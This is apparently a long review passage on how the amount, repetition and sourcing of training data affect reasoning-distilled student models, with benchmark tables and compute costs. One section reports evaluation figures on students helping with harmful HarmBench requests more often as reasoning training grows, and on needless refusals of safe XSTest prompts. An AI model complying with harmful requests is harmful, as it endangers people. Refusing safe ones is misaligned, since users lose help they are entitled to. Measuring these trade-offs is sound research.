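The curves don't contradict the claim by Ye and colleagues, which applied only to models with rich prior knowledge, because the curves include no 32-billion-parameter student like theirs. They also don't conflict with the finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that a selected thousand examples beats a random thousand. OpenThoughts3 is itself heavily selected, and its advantage over the unfiltered baseline also suggests that selection helps.

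A test with another student model also suggests that prior knowledge matters. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which raised its MATH500 score from 43.2 to 83.8. The Qwen student started far ahead and finished with 89.0 on MATH500 and 54.3 on AIME 2024, where Llama reached 37.0. The two models scored almost the same on code. The experiment used only one dataset size, so it shows that the data work for a different model but not how that model's scores grow with more data.

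The project later trained a larger student, though on different tasks. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to act as an agent, a model that completes tasks by running commands and editing files. Training on 100,000 examples raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8, and their data outperformed other open datasets at every size they compared. A large student can evidently use far more than a thousand examples when the skill is new to it. Competition mathematics may be different, because the student has already seen a lot of it in pretraining.

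### How close the student came to its teacher

OpenThinker3-7B averages 55.3 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 64.2 for its teacher, QwQ-32B, and 24.0 for the student before distillation. Distillation therefore closed 78% of the gap to a model more than four times as large. The remaining gap is widest in code, at 13 to 24 points depending on the test, and is under ten points on every mathematics test. Code scores were still rising steeply at a million examples, so more code data looks like the most promising use of a larger budget.

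The student beats QwQ-32B on one test, JEEBench, by 72.4 to 69.9, possibly because of a quirk of the test rather than better reasoning. QwQ-32B fell far behind R1 on JEEBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the paper's comparison of commercial systems, scores only 44.6 there, and Guha and colleagues explain that it sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. QwQ-32B may have lost points in the same way.

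Scores for a single model can also vary a lot within the paper. R1 scores 53.7 on CodeElo, a programming test, in one table and 32.1 in another. Its overall average is 65.3 in the first table and 63.4 in the second, below QwQ-32B's 64.2. This makes it even less certain that QwQ-32B was the weaker teacher.

The student that outperformed R1 at classifying Supreme Court opinions is a clearer case, and it needed far less data. Training on 8,300 answers to 2,000 questions raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 81.9%. Selecting the answers with expert labels instead of a majority vote gave 82.8%. Expanding to 5,400 questions, with one answer each and the same kind of check, gave 82.0%. With about 1,500 test cases, the differences between these three results are too small to be meaningful. On this narrow task, more data seems to stop helping early, which is broadly consistent with the few-example papers.

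### What did not improve

Training on reasoning made the student more likely to help with harmful requests. The team tested this with HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts about cybercrime, disinformation and similar harms, and counted the responses that GPT-4o gave the maximum harm score. It also measured needless refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| 7B model | Reasoning examples | Harmful responses (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
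|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled student | 800,000 | 30.5 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 36.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1,000,000 | 42.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1,200,000 | 55.5 | 5.6 |

Guha and colleagues see a clear trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. The results fit that description, but dataset size alone doesn't explain them well. The harmful share rose by 6 points when the dataset grew almost ninefold, and by nearly 13 points when it grew by a fifth. The question sources and the teacher also changed with the second increase, and either could be responsible. OpenThinker3's training included no safety examples, and the team didn't test whether adding some would have prevented the loss of safety.

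The students also remained unreliable on simple puzzles. The team took short word problems, changed details such as the numbers without changing the solution method, and sampled 100 answers to each version. A model that understands the method should do about equally well on all versions. OpenThinker-32B was right almost every time on two versions of one puzzle and almost never on another. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter LIMO and s1.1 students also varied widely, while OpenAI's o1-preview was much steadier.

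On average across all the puzzles, the LIMO and s1.1 students ranked above QwQ-32B, while OpenThinker3-7B ranked among models with no reasoning training. On this test, the student model's size seems to have mattered more than the amount of distillation data.

### Costs, and the scores in 2026

The team spent 22,000 H100 hours generating answers, or a little over a minute of one chip's time per example. Training took 25,000 A100 hours, spread over 512 chips for about two days. If compute grows in proportion to the data, a version with 100,000 examples would need about a twelfth as much for each step. Going from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples raised scores by 15 points on AIME 2024 and by less than 3 on GPQA Diamond.

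Larger students take more compute to train. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter student for one epoch on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples took about 20 hours on 16 H100 chips, or 320 chip-hours. At that rate, five epochs on all 1.2 million examples would take roughly 19,000 chip-hours.

The scores date from mid-2025, when OpenThinker3-7B's average of 55.3 put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (47.4) and just behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with extended thinking (56.3). The project has since moved to newer Qwen3 students and to agent tasks, where small models are still weak. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 examples from their four best sources. It solved 29% of a 100-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues, and 8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test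 of command-line work.

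## Whether new questions, repeated answers or repeated training does the work

A team that wants to train a student for longer can add new questions, collect more answers to the questions it has, or pass over the same examples more times. The amount of training is the product of the three:

$$\text{examples processed} = \text{questions} \times \text{answers per question} \times \text{epochs}$$

OpenThoughts3 has 75,000 questions with 16 answers each, and training for 5 epochs means the student processes 6 million examples, counting repeats. An extra answer takes more of the teacher's time, while an extra epoch doesn't require the teacher. Guha and colleagues' scaling curves can't show which factor raised the scores, because the numbers of questions and answers grew together. Later experiments separate the factors better.

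### New questions

Li, Emad and colleagues (*NaturalThoughts*, 2025) drew on a collection of 2.8 million questions in subjects from engineering to law and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, apparently once each. Their larger datasets therefore add new questions, whereas the largest OpenThoughts3 datasets mostly add more answers to the same questions. They trained for 10 epochs on 1,000 examples, 6 on 10,000 and 8 on the larger sets, so examples were repeated about as often in the small datasets as in the large ones.

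The table shows scores after training on randomly chosen examples. MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions) and SuperGPQA (about 26,500) are broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Student | Examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
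| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 41.8 | 79.0 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 | 42.6 | 80.8 | 62.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500,000 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,000 | 63.5 | 86.3 | 78.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10,000 | 65.6 | 87.4 | 78.4 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100,000 | 67.6 | 88.5 | 78.9 | 50.6 |

Li and colleagues report no saturation up to 500,000 examples. That is true of GPQA Diamond and MATH500, but the Llama student's SuperGPQA score and the Qwen student's MMLU-Pro score stopped rising at 100,000.

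Large students do benefit from more data, but the gains are modest on tests where they already do well. The few-example papers used 32-billion-parameter students and Guha and colleagues mostly used 7-billion ones, so it was possible that only small students need a lot of data. But between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the 70-billion-parameter student gained 4.6 points on SuperGPQA, more than the 8-billion-parameter student (3.9), and the test has too many questions for a gain of that size to be luck. On MATH500, it gained only 2.2 points, against 9.7 for the smaller student. With 1,000 examples, the larger student was already close to DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter student, which trained on 800,000 and scored 65.2 on GPQA Diamond and 78.5 on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues didn't test competition mathematics at the level of AIME, where Ye and colleagues made their strongest claims.

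Careful selection helped less here than in the few-example papers. With the 8-billion-parameter student, a random thousand examples beat the LIMO set on all four tests and roughly matched s1. At 10,000 examples, choosing questions on which R1 and an ordinary model disagreed raised the GPQA Diamond score from 37.6 to 39.7. Sampling equally from every topic lowered it to 32.7, so covering more subjects isn't enough to make new questions useful.

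Li and colleagues also compared their data with OpenThoughts3, using the Qwen student. Training on 500,000 random examples of their data gave higher scores than training on all 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples on every test except MATH500, where the OpenThoughts3 student scored 91.2 and theirs scored 83.1. Going from 100,000 to 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 62.8 to 59.1 and left the SuperGPQA score about the same. One explanation is that OpenThoughts3 adds few new questions over that range. Another is that Li and colleagues cut off answers at 16,384 tokens, which probably hurts students trained to write very long traces. They measured 46.9 on GPQA Diamond for a student that scored 53.7 in Guha and colleagues' own tests.

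### More passes over the same examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the amount of training and varied how much of it was repetition. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for a reasoning trace.) They started from base models, which have had no post-training, and built nested datasets that doubled in size from 200 to 51,200 examples. They trained a separate model for each combination of dataset size and number of epochs, up to 51,200 updates.

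With a batch size of one, the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of epochs. A student can use the full budget of 51,200 updates by seeing 51,200 examples once or 1,600 examples 32 times. The team tuned the learning rate on the single pass over 51,200 examples, so the settings should, if anything, have favored the large dataset.

The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for runs that used the full budget. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in a sample of the training text that match the student's top prediction.

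| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Its token accuracy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Much of the difference comes from unfinished answers. After one epoch, the Olmo students finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. If those rates apply to the two Olmo runs in the table, about 72% of the finished answers were right after one epoch and 44% after 32. The one-epoch student probably finished mostly easy problems, so its higher accuracy on finished answers doesn't mean it reasoned better. The completion rates suggest that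 much of what repetition taught was how to finish a long trace.

The same problem may explain why small amounts of data made the OpenThoughts student worse at programming. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) found that two other small students' scores on competitive programming fell as the dataset grew, then rose steadily. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) puts this valley between 1,000 and 30,000 examples and uses 50,000 to avoid it.

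Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using memorization as the signal to stop adding epochs, which means stopping when token accuracy on the training data approaches 100%. Olmo's score leveled off at about that point. Rising loss on traces kept out of training is the usual warning of overfitting, but here scores improved while that loss rose. The Qwen students did get worse with more epochs, and the smaller one peaked at eight. But under a fixed budget, more epochs also means fewer examples, so part of that decline could come from having too little data.

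Here too, it made little difference whether the training traces had correct final answers. Olmo3-7B scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 after 16 epochs on traces with wrong final answers and 37.3 after the same training on correct ones. The wrong answers may have come from harder questions, which would make up for the errors.

### Does repetition replace new data?

These results conflict with the OpenThoughts curves less than the title suggests. Kopiczko and colleagues trained on their largest dataset for only one epoch, whereas Guha and colleagues trained on theirs for five and let the number of updates grow with the data. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that more data helped once the update budget could grow. In a second set of runs, they trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics traces from a Qwen3-8B teacher, with a budget of either 6,400 or 25,600 updates. Within each row of the table, the number of epochs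 stays fixed and the number of examples quadruples.

| Epochs | Score with 6,400 updates | Score with 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 (6,400 examples) | 13.3 (25,600 examples) |
| 4 | 22.1 (1,600) | 24.1 (6,400) |
| 8 | 25.4 (800) | 33.3 (3,200) |
| 16 | 26.1 (400) | 35.5 (1,600) |
| 32 | 24.5 (200) | 30.1 (800) |

More examples helped in every row. The best pass rate, the share of problems the student solved at least once in several attempts, rose from 55.0 to 66.6. With a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the best pass rate fell from 54.0 to 49.5 when the budget grew, so extra data helps only if the teacher is good enough. A sensible policy would be to repeat the examples until the student has learned them, then spend any remaining budget on new ones.

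The OpenThoughts students with the smallest datasets may well have been undertrained. Guha and colleagues trained them for seven epochs on 1,000 or 3,160 examples, while two of the three models in Kopiczko and colleagues' grid were still improving at 16 epochs. More repetition might have raised the students' scores and made the OpenThoughts curve less steep.

There are reasons to doubt this inference. The OpenThoughts team searched for good settings at each size, and its student had already been through post-training, so it may have needed less practice at finishing answers than a base model. The improvement from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples is also harder to dismiss because the number of epochs was five throughout, though extra epochs on the 100,000 might have recovered some of it. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would compare 32 epochs on a small sample of OpenThoughts3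 with five epochs on all of it.

### More answers to the same questions

At 31,600 examples, Guha and colleagues could replace most of their questions with extra answers with little loss in performance. Other teams found that new questions help more than extra answers when a dataset grows. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) increased both the number of questions and the number of answers to each. Both changes raised scores, but questions accounted for more of the improvement in a least-squares fit. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) reports that additional solutions to programming problems helped small students most. The 32-billion-parameter student improved less and might be nearing the limit of what it can learn from more solutions to "existing problem types".

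The most detailed evidence comes from OpenThoughts-Agent, for which Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments in the style of OpenThoughts3, training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples each time. Each example consists of a task and a record of the teacher's attempt at it, including the commands it ran and the results. As with reasoning data, the source of the tasks mattered most. Scores on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from zero to about 32% across 95 ways of producing tasks. Choosing tasks to which GPT-5 wrote long responses again beat random selection, by about 3 points on average.

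To go beyond 10,000 examples, the team first collected more attempts at the same tasks. Increasing the number of examples from 31,600 to 100,000 this way brought no further improvement. The SWE-bench score rose by 3 points and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score fell by 2, both within the margin of error. The team couldn't simply draw more tasks from its sources, because one of them, a question-and-answer site about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997.

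A language model then rewrote the Tezos tasks, for example by adding constraints or making them harder, which turned the 997 problems into more than 21,000 differently worded tasks. With the rewritten tasks in the mixture, going from 31,600 to 100,000 examples raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score by 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those gains amount to about eight of the 100 tasks in the SWE-bench sample and four or five of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

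Rewriting had not helped at 10,000 examples, so it seems to help only when different tasks run short. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the team also gave more attempts to tasks that drew long responses from a small GPT-5 model. It's also unclear what counts as a new question, because a harder version of an old task can require a different solution even if the underlying problem is the same.

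Adding sources didn't help in the same way. With 100,000 examples, students trained on 4, 8 and 16 sources scored 45.3, 49.0 and 40.3 on the SWE-bench sample, and the 16-source student also did worst on the other two tests. The team kept four sources. As with OpenThoughts3, the added sources were ranked lower, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of variety itself.

The agent experiments are further evidence that a better model isn't always a better teacher. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five candidates on these benchmarks, yet its student scored lowest on all three. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that student scored 3.8%, compared with 8.6% for the student of GLM-4.7, an open model. The gap is clearer than the one between R1 and QwQ-32B. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, which might have left the student with less to imitate, but the team didn't test this.

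### Learning from the student's own attempts

All of these methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation that its training didn't cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher grades every token of it. In the notation of the earlier formula, the reward for token *y*_t is

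$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the student gave its chosen word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The reward is then ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tests this by building on OpenThoughts3. The company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the dataset in the ordinary way, using what it calls 400,000 prompts. These are probably examples, since the dataset has only about 75,000 questions. The model reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 examples, its score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, and the company extended that line to estimate that reaching 70% would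 take about 2 million. That is 14 points per tenfold increase in data, the same rate as OpenThinker3-7B's between 100,000 and 1.2 million examples.

On-policy distillation raised the student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates, using some 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this took one ninth of the compute that the additional ordinary training would need, or about one thirtieth if the teacher's traces don't already exist. Both ratios depend on extrapolating to 2 million examples, because the company didn't run that training. The Qwen team had earlier reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, which rewards a student only for getting the final answer right. Starting from 55.0% on AIME 2024, its student reached 74.4% with on-policy distillation in 1,800 GPU hours and 67.6% with reinforcement learning in 17,920.

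This makes a further tenfold increase in ordinary distillation data look like a poor choice for anyone who can run the teacher. The method is less useful to someone copying a closed model, because the teacher has to supply probabilities for text that the student wrote, and many public interfaces return only the model's own text. The student also needs ordinary distillation first, so that its attempts are worth grading.

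Reinforcement learning brought a similar reduction in the data Raoof and colleagues needed for agent tasks. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 24.3 over seven benchmarks after training on 10,000 examples and 27.4 after 100,000. Another version, trained on 10,000 examples and then on 5,000 tasks with reinforcement learning, averaged 27.9.

### The case for quality over quantity

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale. They cite s1, LIMO, a study of mathematics data and two studies of models that process images as well as text, one of which Yu led. They also cite an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which fits the idea that a student model first learns the form of a long answer.

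Yu and colleagues don't mention OpenThoughts or *NaturalThoughts* in their discussion of quantity, although both are in their bibliography. Most of the evidence they cite there shows that small datasets can work well, which doesn't rule out larger ones working better. Ye and colleagues' scores were still rising at 2,000 examples. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples, but this also doesn't rule out larger gains from more data. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings in the field are correlational.

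A more serious objection is that large-scale distillation can damage other abilities. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports strong mathematics and code results from 800 selected examples and argues that scaling up often lowers performance outside the training subjects. The fall in the OpenThoughts3 student's MMLU-Pro score fits this, unless the token limit caused it. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that Olmo3-7B lost less general knowledge when trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when given the same number of updates on new ones. But the students in *NaturalThoughts* held steady or improved on both broad tests as their training data grew to 500,000 examples. Their questions covered many subjects beyond mathematics, code and science, so the damage may come more from narrow training data than from the size of the dataset.
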